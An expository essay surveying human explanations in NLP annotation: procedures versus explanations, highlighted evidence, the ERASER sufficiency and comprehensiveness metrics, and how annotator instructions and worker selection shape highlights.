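### What a rule about husbands leaves out

A rule that chooses "married" whenever "and her husband" appears between two names gives the right label for "Ana Ruiz and her husband Tom Lee attended the opening". The rule also chooses "married" for "Ana Ruiz and her husband met Tom Lee", which is wrong because Lee is the person the couple met.

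Someone who knew why the first label was right would not make this mistake. "Her" refers to Ruiz in both sentences, but "husband" describes Lee only in the first, where his name comes directly after it. In the second, the husband is one of the people who meet Lee, and people do not normally meet themselves. The rule only requires three words to be in a certain place, so it contains none of this knowledge.

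A programmer could improve the rule by allowing nothing else between the names. It would then abstain on the sentence about the meeting. But it would still label Ruiz and Lee "married" in "Mary Cole arrived with her sister Ana Ruiz and her husband Tom Lee", where Lee could be Cole's husband. A reader can see the ambiguity, and the programmer could add an exception for it. Every such repair draws on the programmer's understanding of the language.

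Hancock and colleagues found a real rule with a similar fault. An annotator had written that two people were married because "husband" came right before person 1, the first of the two names in the sentence. The correct translation of this rule was 13.6% accurate. A version that looked for "husband" before person 2 was 66.2% accurate, although the annotator hadn't said that. Word order probably explains the difference. In "Ana Ruiz and her husband Tom Lee", the wife's name comes first and "husband" introduces the second name. When "husband" introduces the first name, the wife is often someone mentioned earlier, and the second name is somebody else's.

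Only about 8% of the pairs in this task were married. If the 13.6% covers just the sentences to which the rule applied, the rule was hardly better than calling every pair married. It presumably worked for the sentence the annotator was labeling, which is all that an explanation of one label has to do, but it was nearly useless as a procedure for labeling other sentences.

These failures also cast doubt on Tan's comparison of procedures with Aristotle's formal cause, the properties that make a thing what it is. The words "and her husband" between two names are only a sign of marriage. They do not make two people spouses, and as the meeting with Lee shows, a sentence can have those words between two names without suggesting that the two people are married.

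The comparison works better when a rule defines the label. Suppose a dataset's makers call a review "positive" whenever the reviewer gave the film at least seven stars out of ten. "It has eight stars, and seven or more count as positive" is a procedure that also completely explains the label. The same is true of games. Hancock and colleagues mention a 2011 system by Dan Goldwasser and Dan Roth that learned the rules of a card game from written instructions. If the rules allow a player to put a red seven on a black eight, citing them explains why the move is legal. Tan's claim that procedures do not explain therefore needs an exception for labels that exist by convention.

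### Instructions and records of what happened

People also use "procedure" for something that has already happened. At a cash machine, "Insert the card and type your number" is an instruction, while "The machine read the card, the bank checked the balance, and the machine released the notes" is a record of events. A customer could not follow the record as instructions, but it partly explains why the money came out.

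This difference partly resolves an apparent conflict between Tan and David Broniatowski, whom Tan cites. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Broniatowski counts a description of the process that led to an algorithm's output as an explanation. He contrasts this with an interpretation, which tells people what the output means for them. Tan denies that instructions are explanations. Both can be right, because a description of how a program reached an answer does not have to be an instruction.

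Sometimes the same sentence can be used in both ways. "If 'and her husband' stands between the two names, choose 'married'" could be an instruction to a new annotator or a complete description of a program that does nothing else. As a description, it explains why the program answered "married" for Ruiz and Lee in the sentence about the meeting, but since that answer is wrong, it cannot explain why the answer is correct.

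An explanation can work well as an instruction for reaching a label even if it is a false record of how the annotator reached it. The annotator who cited "her husband" within three words of person 2 is unlikely to have reached the label by counting words. More likely, the annotator read the sentence, understood that the two were married, and then looked for a rule in the vocabulary that the parser accepted. The rule might still work on many other sentences.

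A request for "the steps" could mean "How could someone else reach this label?" or "How did you reach it?" Researchers who study human reasoning need the answer to the second question, while those who want rules for a program need the answer to the first and can use steps that nobody has ever followed.

### Decomposed questions and worked solutions

StrategyQA, a dataset Mor Geva and colleagues released in 2021, shows why Tan found the line between procedures and mechanisms subtle in question answering. Its yes-or-no questions do not mention the steps needed to answer them, and annotators broke each one into simpler questions. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" becomes "When did Aristotle live?", "When was the laptop invented?" and a question about which came first.

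As written, this is a procedure that anyone with an encyclopedia can follow, and it works equally well for Napoleon. Once a person fills in the answers, it becomes a good account of why the answer is "no". Aristotle lived in the fourth century BC and the laptop was invented in the twentieth century, so Aristotle did not use one. The account omits only the fact that nobody can use a device before it exists, which every reader can supply.

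Someone who applies the rule about husbands learns only that the words "and her husband" stand between the names. Following the steps about the laptop, however, gives a person the facts that make the answer correct, because the author chose the steps with those facts in mind. A decomposition is thus a procedure before someone carries it out and most of a proximal mechanism afterwards. How to classify a dataset therefore depends a good deal on whether it contains only the questions or also the answers.

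Mathematics has similar cases. Suppose a jug holds three quarters of a litre, a glass holds an eighth, and we want to know how many glasses the jug will fill. One solution is to turn the second fraction upside down and multiply, which gives ¾ × 8 = 6. Another is to reason that a whole litre would fill eight glasses, so three quarters of a litre fills three quarters of eight, which is six. Both solutions multiply ¾ by 8, but only the second gives a reason for doing so. In 1976 the mathematics educator Richard Skemp called the kind of knowledge behind the first "rules without reasons".

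Unlike the rule about husbands, the rule for dividing fractions always works as long as the second fraction isn't zero. So a procedure can be completely reliable without explaining anything. A pupil who knows only this rule can answer some of Ylikoski's what-if questions, such as how many glasses a larger jug would fill, by applying it to other numbers. But the pupil can't use the rule to decide which problems call for division. If the question were how much is left in the jug after someone pours one glass, the same steps would give a wrong answer.

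Written solutions often contain more than one kind of explanation. GSM8K, a 2021 collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, includes one about someone who sells hair clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The solution divides 48 by 2, identifies the result as the clips sold in May, and adds the two months together. A pupil could reuse these steps with other numbers, so they are a procedure. Identifying the 24 as clips sold in May also gives part of the reason for adding it to 48. Tan's categories fit the parts of this solution better than the whole.

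### Testing instructions and explanations separately

If procedures and explanations are different, models may learn different things from them. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) describes two ways such data could help, by supplying information a model lacks or by specifying the task further, which narrows down what counts as a good model. A rule for spotting married couples mostly specifies the task, while the date of the laptop's invention supplies information to a model that does not already know it. A model that can infer the task from the input may gain nothing from a description of it.

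Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested how instructions and explanations affect language models' performance in *Can Language Models Learn from Explanations in Context?* (2022). They gave the models a few solved examples from each of 40 difficult tasks. Some prompts also contained instructions for the task, and some followed each answer with an explanation. Others replaced the explanations with control texts, such as the same words in scrambled order or explanations from other examples. Genuine explanations improved performance more than the controls did, but only for large models.

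A general rule for a task should remain useful beside a different example of that task, while an account of one particular answer should not. The control with exchanged explanations showed that the match between example and explanation mattered, which suggests that the models were not just extracting general rules. This evidence is only indirect, because Lampinen and colleagues did not sort their explanations into rules and accounts of particular answers.

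*Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), by Yizhong Wang and colleagues, built the separation into its dataset. Each of its 1,616 tasks has a definition, which tells the reader how to get from an input to an output, and examples that each come with a short explanation, so the researchers could include or omit each part when training a model. In tests on new tasks, a definition with a few correct examples worked well, and adding the explanations made the results worse. The model had about three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas the largest in Lampinen's study had 280 billion, so the two findings are compatible. Later models have far surpassed those used in both studies.

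Neither experiment isolates Tan's distinction, because an explanation attached to an example can be a rule. A more direct test would pair the same labelled sentences once with the rule about "and her husband" and once with the account of whom "her" and "husband" describe. Each time, the model would then label "Ana Ruiz and her husband met Tom Lee", for which the rule and the account lead to different labels. Ordinary test sentences would not show which of them the model had learned, because a husband's name nearly always follows the word "husband" in such sentences.

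## Marked evidence in the text

Evidence, such as the marked words "her husband", includes no rule for other sentences and does not show whom the words describe. Tan denies that evidence alone explains a label. In Tan's example about the album *No Way Out*, the evidence is two whole sentences, with nothing about how they lead to the label "supports". Tan found nothing like evidence among the explanations that psychologists describe, but thinks it could still help to train models or check their output.

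### When the reader can supply the link

Perhaps a highlight just leaves more to the reader than a written explanation does. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) discusses an e-SNLI pair in which a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" on it in the hypothesis. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying". Anyone who knows English can see that the man cannot do both at once, so the highlight is enough to explain this contradiction, and a written explanation would only take longer to read.

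Marked words succeed as an explanation when there is only one plausible link between them and the label, and everyone knows that link. The words "sweatshirt" and "tank top" had more than one plausible link, since two annotators marked them for unrelated reasons. Other links require special knowledge. In a report of a clinical trial, a marked "p = 0.31" justifies the label "no significant difference", but only to readers who know some statistics.

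Readers may also want to know why a text has one label rather than another. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), drawing on research on human explanation, gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which explains why Elmo drank but not why he chose water over tea. Highlights have the same limitation. In the dataset HateXplain, which labels posts as "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal", a marked insult can show why a post is not "normal" but may not show why it is "hate speech" rather than "offensive".

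The obvious link can also be wrong when the highlight comes from a model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a classifier with two parts, a selector that marks words and a predictor that sees only the marked words. The classifier is given the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" and wrongly answers "negative", with "disappointed" marked. The selector had learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and it marked "disappointed" because people mark such words. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the answer, but a reader who saw the highlight would conclude that the classifier gave a mild complaint too much weight.

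The example is fictional, but Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether the marks of real two-part systems carry information that readers would miss. They trained another classifier on the positions of the marks alone. It predicted one system's decisions on film reviews 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They acknowledge that this does not prove the system's predictor used the positions.

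Tan's argument is too strong for "sits" and "laying", where nothing of interest is missing, but it is right about most harder cases. With a highlight, readers have to guess the relation and may never find out that they guessed wrong, whereas they can check a relation that is stated, as in "a violin is an instrument".

### "Rationale", "highlight" or "evidence"

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the term "rationale" for marked words goes back to a 2007 study by Omar Zaidan and colleagues, in which annotators marked text to justify their labels. In 2016, Tao Lei and colleagues used the term for the words that a model selects.

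Jacovi and Goldberg prefer "highlight" to "rationale" because "rationale" already has several meanings in the field, and because it suggests that whoever selected the words was trying to justify something. An annotator who marks "disappointed" may well have had that intention, but a program can mark the same word without any. Wiegreffe and Marasović adopted "highlight" for the second reason. They note that fact-checking researchers usually call highlights "evidence".

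Tan, by contrast, recommends either "evidence" or "rationale", to keep researchers from calling everything an explanation. The proposals conflict over "rationale" because Tan worries that readers will expect an account of how the label follows, while Jacovi and Goldberg worry that readers will imagine a model with human intentions.

"Rationale" has since become even less specific. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) and *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* use it for free-form explanations that language models write, while *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) uses it for marked words. "Highlight" at least identifies a format. "Evidence" also implies that the marked words support the label, which is not true of some highlights.

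Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish two ways of reading a highlight. It may be a summary made before a decision, which should contain everything the decision requires. Or it may be evidence for a decision already made, and then it must support that decision but can leave out other support. The e-SNLI workers saw the label before they marked anything, so their highlights are evidence. Some common measures nevertheless require highlights to be complete.

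### How ERASER scores a highlight

The ERASER benchmark, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled from seven existing datasets, includes two such measures. Both compare a model's confidence before and after someone removes part of the input. Let *x* be the full input, *r* the highlight and *y* the label that the model predicts from *x*. Then p(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives this label, and the scores are:

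- sufficiency = p(*y*|*x*) − p(*y*|*r*)
- comprehensiveness = p(*y*|*x*) − p(*y*|*x* without *r*)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the model is almost as confident with only the marked words as with the whole text. The name is confusing, since a high score means the highlight is insufficient. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model loses confidence without the marked words. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident without the words marked as supporting its answer.

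DeYoung and colleagues designed the scores as a rough test of whether the words a model highlights influenced its prediction. Applied to human highlights, the same formulas test whether a model can make a prediction using only the words a person chose.

Suppose a model gives the review "A great cast and a great script, but it runs long" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and gives an empty text 0.50. The table shows invented results for three highlights.

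| Marked text | Probability from marked text alone | Probability from the rest | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first "great" | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Both uses of "great" | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| The whole review | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

If a text contains "great" twice, marking one of them validly justifies the label, but the marking's comprehensiveness is close to zero because the model can still use the other. Carton and colleagues found such a case in a dataset of Wikipedia comments, where an annotator marked one personal attack and overlooked a second. Removing the marked attack lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001.

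Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that a highlight must be sufficient but need not be comprehensive. They think researchers ask for comprehensive highlights because it is otherwise hard to test whether a model used the marked words. Incomplete human highlights also distort scores when they serve as the correct answer. If the annotator marked one "great" and a model marks both, half of the model's marks count as errors, and its F1 score is 0.67 even though its highlight is more complete.

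Marking the whole review gives the best scores in the table but doesn't show the reader which words matter, so Lei and colleagues also required highlights to be short. Even a short highlight with excellent scores shows only that the words matter to the model, not how they support the label.

The scores depend heavily on the model, too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how to inflate them by adding a detector for missing words, so that the model can respond differently to incomplete texts. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score on the task stayed at 58.2. Comparisons between models can mislead even without such manipulation. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) warns that a score of 0.25 could be nearly the best possible for one model and mediocre for another,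 even if the two differ only in the random starting point of their training. Researchers still use both measures; *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, reports log-probability versions of them.

### Labels that rest on absence

A comment gets the label "no personal attack" because it contains no attack. In the Wikipedia dataset, annotators highlighted the attacks they found, so they had nothing to highlight in a polite comment. Carton and colleagues report that highlights cover about 35% of the words in comments with attacks and under 5% in those without.

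Neutral pairs in e-SNLI have a similar problem. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the premise "A shirtless man wearing white shorts" and the hypothesis "A man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk". The highlighted words, "man" and "running on the sidewalk", all come from the hypothesis because the instructions allowed workers to mark only the hypothesis in neutral pairs. The same words would fit a premise about a man running on a sidewalk, but the label would then be "entailment". The pair is neutral because the premise mentions neither running nor a sidewalk, and a reader has to check the entire premise to know that. Marking the entire premise would be accurate but would not single out any part of it.

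A sentence can state that information is missing, as in "The premise does not say whether the man is running," but a highlight cannot. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that the e-SNLI highlights were only an intermediate step towards written explanations, which provide the actual justification for a neutral label. They advise researchers to check whether marked words could explain a label before collecting highlights for it.

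Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving such examples out. The fact-checking dataset FEVER has a third label, "not enough information", but the ERASER version includes only claims that the text supports or refutes. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) used news articles labelled for signs of forced labour and asked models for highlights only when an article contained the sign in question.

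Classifiers can also rely on the absence of a feature. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a classifier that defaults to one label when it finds no words typical of the others. *What is Missing?* (2026) argues that standard attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output, miss most evidence of this kind. They are applied to images of the predicted class, which don't contain the thing whose absence matters. The remedy is to test whether that thing suppresses the response in inputs that contain it. For a polite comment, the equivalent would be to insert an insult and see whether the label changes.

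### How human highlights affected accurate models

Carton and colleagues tested human highlights from six datasets on four kinds of model. The most accurate was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The others included two older statistical methods, logistic regression and random forests. The researchers subtracted the sufficiency difference from 1 so that higher scores were better on both measures. They also counted negative differences as zero.

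In five of the six datasets, human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, so RoBERTa, the better model, depended more on the unmarked text. Comprehensiveness was higher for the stronger models, but it was only 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa.

Polite comments produced a strange result. Their nearly empty highlights seemed highly sufficient, because RoBERTa answered "no attack" even when it received no text. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by calculating how much of the gap between an empty input and the full text the highlight closes:

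normalised sufficiency = [p(*y*|*r*) − p(*y*|empty)] / [p(*y*|*x*) − p(*y*|empty)]

Suppose the model gives "no attack" a probability of 0.98 for a polite comment and 0.96 for an empty text. An empty highlight then has a sufficiency of 0.98 on the original scale, which looks excellent, but zero after normalisation.

The researchers also measured RoBERTa's accuracy in three conditions: trained and tested on full texts, trained on full texts but tested on highlights, and trained and tested on highlights. The table combines their overall judgement of accuracy with the differences they found between labels.

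| Dataset | Average share of text marked | Highlights judged by accuracy | Differences between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Movie) | 11.3% | Strong | More comprehensive for negative reviews, even after normalisation |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 34.6% | Poor | No large difference reported |
| Wikipedia comments | 19.1% | Poor | After normalisation, "no attack" highlights barely better than empty ones |
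| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 22.9% | Strong | More comprehensive for false answers, even after normalisation |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 24.0% | Strong | More comprehensive for refuted claims, but normalisation removed most of the gap |
| e-SNLI | 25.2% | Mixed | Sufficiency varied by label; the model was biased towards "neutral" |

The probability scores and accuracy did not always agree. When RoBERTa was given only the highlights, its accuracy fell considerably on e-SNLI, where sufficiency was 0.77, but rose on MultiRC, where sufficiency was 0.85. Accuracy fell on the sentiment treebank, even though its sufficiency was almost the same as MultiRC's. Highlights can therefore lower a model's confidence while raising its accuracy, perhaps by removing distracting text.

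Part of the problem was that highlights are often disconnected words, unlike anything in the training data. Training on highlights improved accuracy on them in four of the six datasets, and the improvement was significant for e-SNLI. Carton and colleagues saw this as promising for teaching models with human explanations.

A less encouraging possibility is that the e-SNLI result may arise because the pattern of marking reveals the label. The instructions told annotators to mark no words in the premise of a neutral pair, but at least one in the premise of an entailment or contradiction pair. Once the unmarked words are removed, an empty premise therefore indicates "neutral", whatever the remaining words mean. A model trained on the marked words could learn this cue, which would be useless for new pairs that nobody had marked.

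Human highlights did worse in a later medical study. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) compared classifiers that identify the primary site of a cancer. Those trained on full reports were the most accurate, and those trained only on human highlights were the least accurate. The highlights were about as sufficient as those in earlier non-medical studies but less comprehensive, which suggests that the unmarked text also contained useful evidence.

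Carton and colleagues then removed words from the marked evidence at random to see how quickly each score fell. In the film reviews, the sentiment treebank and the Wikipedia comments, the remaining marked words stayed fairly sufficient, but comprehensiveness dropped quickly. This pattern suggests redundancy. With the two uses of "great", for example, one is enough for the prediction, so returning either to the unmarked text undoes the effect of removing both. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency dropped quickly and comprehensiveness slowly, which suggests that the marked words are needed together, just as "sits" contradicts nothing without "laying".

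Some of RoBERTa's failures were due to the model rather than the annotators. For the man on the couch, the marked words scored 0.002 on sufficiency, although they are all a person needs. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model, which had not learned that "sits" and "laying" conflict. They attribute another highlight's score of 0.005 to the annotator. That highlight, from Tan's later album example, left out the album's title, without which nobody can tell what came out in 1997. The two scores are nearly identical, so one has to read the examples to tell which highlight was at fault.

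### Which highlights are complete?

A researcher who wants to measure comprehensiveness has to know whether annotators tried to mark all the evidence, but published descriptions of the same datasets conflict on this.

| Dataset | DeYoung and colleagues | Carton and colleagues | Wiegreffe and Marasović |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Comprehensive | Not comprehensive | Note the disagreement |
| e-SNLI | Comprehensive | Comprehensive | Not comprehensive |
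| MultiRC | Comprehensive | Comprehensive in the dataset description, not comprehensive in the results | No verdict |

Carton and colleagues believed that e-SNLI's instructions told workers to mark every relevant word. Wiegreffe and Marasović correctly object that the instructions did not let workers mark the premise in neutral pairs, and that one piece of evidence was enough for a neutral or contradictory pair. But some of the disagreement may come from different ideas of completeness, because a short contradictory pair often contains only the one conflict that the worker marks.

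The MultiRC entries come from the same paper but conflict. In the dataset section, highlights are expected to be complete because each contains the two to four sentences needed for an answer. The results section describes it as surprising that highlights assumed to be incomplete scored so well. A highlight can contain enough sentences for an answer and still omit others that support it, so the way people collected the data does not justify expecting complete highlights.

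Comprehensiveness scores cannot settle these disputes, because a model may not use the evidence that annotators left unmarked. The film-review highlights had the second-highest comprehensiveness for RoBERTa, although their annotators were not told to mark everything. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend that dataset makers publish their exact instructions, because people so often guess wrong from short descriptions. For three of their datasets, DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence in some or all of the test examples.

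### Comparisons with newer models

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* repeated the sufficiency test on four language models, including the 2024 model ModernBERT, and on six datasets. Highlights with good scores did not reliably help the models learn. ModernBERT was on average more confident with the highlights alone than with the full text. The study proposes renaming the measure "contextual impact", because it shows how the surrounding words affect the model more than it shows how informative the highlighted words are.

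The models also tended to be right more often on examples with high, supposedly bad, sufficiency scores. This may be partly due to the formula. The study measures the probability of the correct label, and a model that gives this label a probability of only 0.2 for the full text cannot have a sufficiency score above 0.2. Examples that the model gets wrong therefore tend to have low scores, however good their highlights are.

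The study's results for HateXplain are easier to interpret. Several people marked each post, and the study compared the words that any annotator marked with those that all of them marked. The larger set gave better sufficiency scores for all four models and mostly better training results. Longer highlights have an advantage on sufficiency anyway, but the training results suggest that words only some annotators marked can also be useful evidence.

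Brandl and Eberle compared human highlights with two kinds of model highlight. For the first, they asked four language models to classify a text and then mark the words that supported the answer. For the second, they applied attribution methods to the models' internal calculations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their study now covers newer models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

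The words that models marked agreed moderately with human highlights on English film reviews, with scores mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On claims about climate change, scores were only 0.12 to 0.24. The three human annotators also found this task hard, averaging 0.36 among themselves. In the forced-labour articles, agreement reached 0.48 for excessive overtime, where words such as "hours" stand out, but no more than 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability, which articles often describe less directly. Agreement between people and models seems highest where the link between word and label is obvious.

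The attribution methods often gave the highest importance to formatting, such as the special marker that opens the input, or to publishers' names and dates. A model may need the opening marker to process any text, so the marker's high importance can accurately reflect what influenced the output. But the marker is in every input, so it isn't evidence that an article describes forced labour.

Brandl and Eberle then masked the marked words and measured how much the model's preference for its answer fell. Masking the models' own choices caused the steepest fall, ahead of human highlights and attributions. This comparison favours both models and people, because the researchers first sorted the words that models and people had marked by how much masking them changed the answer. When they masked the models' choices in random order, the effect was weaker.

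*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison beyond text. It traces a model's answers to passages, images and seconds of audio or video by measuring the model's attention to each. Agreement with human-marked evidence is measured by how often the method ranks a marked part above an unmarked one, so chance is 0.5. The score was 0.83 for documents and 0.64 for video.

Yan and colleagues report this agreement separately from tests of what the model used, because the two can differ. In those tests, they replaced parts of the input with blank text, silence or black frames of the same length and measured how much less probable the model's answer became. Hiding the parts their method had selected lowered the probability more than hiding random ones, but the effect was small for video, because neighbouring seconds show much the same thing and the model can use one when another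 is hidden. The same can happen in a review that says "great" twice.

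## What annotators are asked and what they can know

Annotators whose highlights serve as a standard for models did not all answer the same question. Explanation datasets share the general question "Why is [input] assigned [label]?", but researchers seldom ask annotators that question in that form. Tan considers it too open-ended to produce useful explanations. For a positive film review, "the reviewer liked the film" and "the reviewer gave it four stars" are both true answers, but neither would help anyone train or test a model. Researchers therefore ask annotators a narrower question, which Tan calls a proxy question.

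The proxy questions that Tan collected differ a good deal. Dong Huk Park and colleagues had people complete the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", which prompts them to list what they can see. Hongming Zhang and colleagues asked annotators how they would decide which noun a pronoun refers to, which prompts them to describe a method. Maarten Sap and colleagues asked which stereotype a social media post refers to.

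### Two questions about one film review

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators of film reviews to mark the "most important words and phrases" that would persuade someone to see the film. In negative reviews, annotators marked what would tell someone not to see it. They had to mark enough to be convincing, but not everything, and they could skim plot summaries. Cansu Sen and colleagues (2020), whose instructions Tan reprints, asked for "ALL words that reflect this sentiment", and their annotators clicked on one word at a time.

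Suppose a review labeled "positive" reads, "A pleasant score and charming costumes. I have seen it four times, and I am going again on Friday." An annotator following Sen's instructions would probably mark "pleasant" and "charming". One following Zaidan's could mark the whole second sentence, because four visits recommend a film more strongly than nice costumes do, even though no word in that sentence is positive. Both annotators are right, but their highlights have no words in common, so either set would score zero when measured against the other. Real reviews would usually produce some overlap.

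Neither question covers how a reviewer weighs good points against bad ones. Tan notes that a review can contain both and that the label often depends on which outweighs the other. Annotators who mark only the words that support the label do not record why those points outweighed the others.

Annotators can answer the same question quite differently. Zaidan and colleagues paid two students to mark passages in reviews, using the same guidelines and software. One marked an average of 5.02 passages per review and the other 10.14. The student who marked more covered 69.6% of the other's passages at least in part, but only 42.3% of that student's own passages overlapped with any the other had marked.

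### How much evidence is enough

Fact-checking researchers ask annotators more similar questions, but they set different standards. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, asked annotators whether they would have "strong reason to believe" the claim if they saw only the selected sentences. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, introduced SciFact, a set of 1,409 scientific claims checked against the abstracts of research papers. Their annotators had to consider whether someone who saw only the selected sentences could reasonably conclude that the claim was true or false, and to remove any sentence that the others made unnecessary.

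An abstract in SciFact can contain several of these minimal sets, each sufficient alone. Of the 995 pairs of a claim and an abstract with evidence, 443 have two or three sets. Allowing several sets suits a claim like FEVER's "Akshay Kumar is an actor", which almost any sentence about one of his films supports. When Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search for all the evidence, an expert added 34 sentences for this claim, mostly from lists of films. Measured against the experts' selections, the ordinary annotators' evidence had a precision of 95.42% but a recall of 72.36%. The low recall came mostly from claims like this one, where the ordinary annotators had stopped once they had enough evidence.

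The two teams also differed over what annotators could assume. Wadden and colleagues considered evidence sufficient if an expert in the field would reasonably accept it. A fall in the amount of virus in patients can therefore support a claim about "favorable clinical responses", even if the abstract never connects the two. Thorne and colleagues wanted annotators not to use their knowledge of the world. They advised against treating a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer as a refutation of "Shakira is Canadian", because people can have two citizenships, although knowing this also requires knowledge of the world. A SciFact annotator might reasonably have accepted the sentence as a refutation.

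### Missing questions

Anyone who uses a dataset needs to know which question its annotators answered, but often can't find out. Tan could not recover the exact question for 8 of 18 papers that collected free-text explanations, or for 3 of 5 that collected procedures. The free-text figure somewhat overstates the problem because, according to Tan's notes, four of the eight papers used explanations that a program had generated or that came from published fact-checks, so there may have been no question to report.

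A much larger survey suggests that poor reporting is common. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025, and found that researchers had released their guidelines for 34.1% of the tasks. The survey covers every kind of annotation, and human coders agreed less on guideline availability than on some other categories.

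### Changing the wording and the workers

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, ran controlled experiments to find out how much these details matter. They noticed that descriptions of the seven ERASER datasets gave either the workers' qualifications or detailed instructions, but never both. (This is a little harsh on FEVER, whose makers reported using trained native speakers of US English.)

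The study used 100 examples from CoS-E and 100 from SST-2, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with only positive and negative labels. It included only examples whose labels were correct and easy to predict. For each example, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the text and its label, then marked each word as important or not.

The choice of workers made a large difference. Mechanical Turk records how often a worker's past submissions were approved. Among workers with approval rates above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations had no words marked, although the researchers had warned in the instructions that they would reject these. Above 95%, the figure was about 1.7%. The true difference may be larger, because workers above 95% also qualified for the lower threshold. But at every level, and even among workers with the site's "Master" qualification, some people marked words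 at random or only the first word. Chiang and Lee therefore chose workers by hand after a trial of ten tasks.

They gave these selected workers seven sets of instructions. The last column of the table shows the agreement (Cohen's kappa) between the SST-2 highlights and Integrated Gradient, a common attribution method.

| Instruction | Words marked, SST-2 | Words marked, CoS-E | Agreement with Integrated Gradient |
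|---|---|---|---|
| Mark words that support the label | 36% | 32% | 0.39 |
| Mark words critical for predicting it | 29% | 43% | 0.40 |
| Mark parts that support it | 32% | 30% | 0.42 |
| Mark parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 36% | 0.35 |
| Mark words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 20% | 0.47 |
| Parts that support it, with examples of short highlights | 36% | 33% | 0.37 |
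| Parts that support it, with examples of long highlights | 45% | 38% | 0.34 |

The question about removal produced the shortest highlights in both datasets. In the invented review, removing "pleasant" or "charming" alone would hardly matter because the other praise would remain. A strict annotator might therefore mark nothing, but Chiang and Lee rejected annotations with no marked words.

Workers marked the most words when shown examples of long highlights, fewer when shown examples of short ones, and the fewest when shown no examples. Changing "support" to "critical for predicting" in the instructions had no consistent effect. When the instructions used "words", the change shortened highlights in SST-2 but lengthened them in CoS-E.

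In SST-2, workers agreed most when answering the question about removal, and the examples did not improve agreement. Most of these patterns disappeared in CoS-E, where agreement was higher overall. Chiang and Lee suggest that this difference arises because the CoS-E texts are shorter and because people agree more about common sense than about films.

The wording also affected which attribution method looked best. Chiang and Lee tested five methods on the same model and SST-2 sentences. Integrated Gradient scored highest against the highlights from the removal question, but two other methods beat it, with 0.42 each, when workers marked the parts critical for predicting the label. With only 100 sentences, small differences could be due to chance, but Integrated Gradient's scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.47, which is enough to change a ranking.

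Later studies have looked at related questions without repeating this experiment. For *LiTEx*, two new annotators received 201 e-SNLI pairs with their labels and written explanations, and highlighted the words that supported each explanation. Their highlights overlapped closely with each other (0.889 out of 1) but less with the original highlights (0.659 and 0.712). *LiTEx* attributes the gap partly to subjectivity. Another likely reason is that the original workers highlighted words before writing anything and could not mark the premise of a neutral pair.

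What annotators do before they are asked for an explanation can also affect the explanation they give. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, asked 104 people to rate how harmful ambiguous social media posts were and to explain each rating. Before starting, 60 of them read about a public dispute and discussed related experiences of their own with a language model. The model then wrote up the conversation as a short first-person story, which they could reread while they worked. Both groups answered the same question about their reasons. In a sample of 24 participants, explanations that relied only on a post's literal wording fell from 40.8% without the conversation to 12.5% with it. Explanations that drew on the writer's own experience, group membership or familiarity with such language rose from 20.8% to 50.8%.

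The people who had the conversation also rated the posts as more harmful, at 3.12 on a five-point scale compared with 2.78. They may have judged the posts differently because their own experience was on their minds. Some may instead have mentioned their experience because the researchers seemed interested in it. The explanations alone are not enough to tell which happened, since people may not know what influenced them.

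### Labelling without being able to explain

Tan doubts that a better question would always produce a good explanation. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A human explanation can train a model or serve as an answer key only if it gives a valid account of why a correct label is correct.
2. People can often choose a correct label without being able to explain it.
3. People who explain their own choices may be wrong about what led to them.
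4. In some tasks, people cannot reliably choose the correct label at all.
5. Researchers therefore cannot assume that annotators' explanations are valid.

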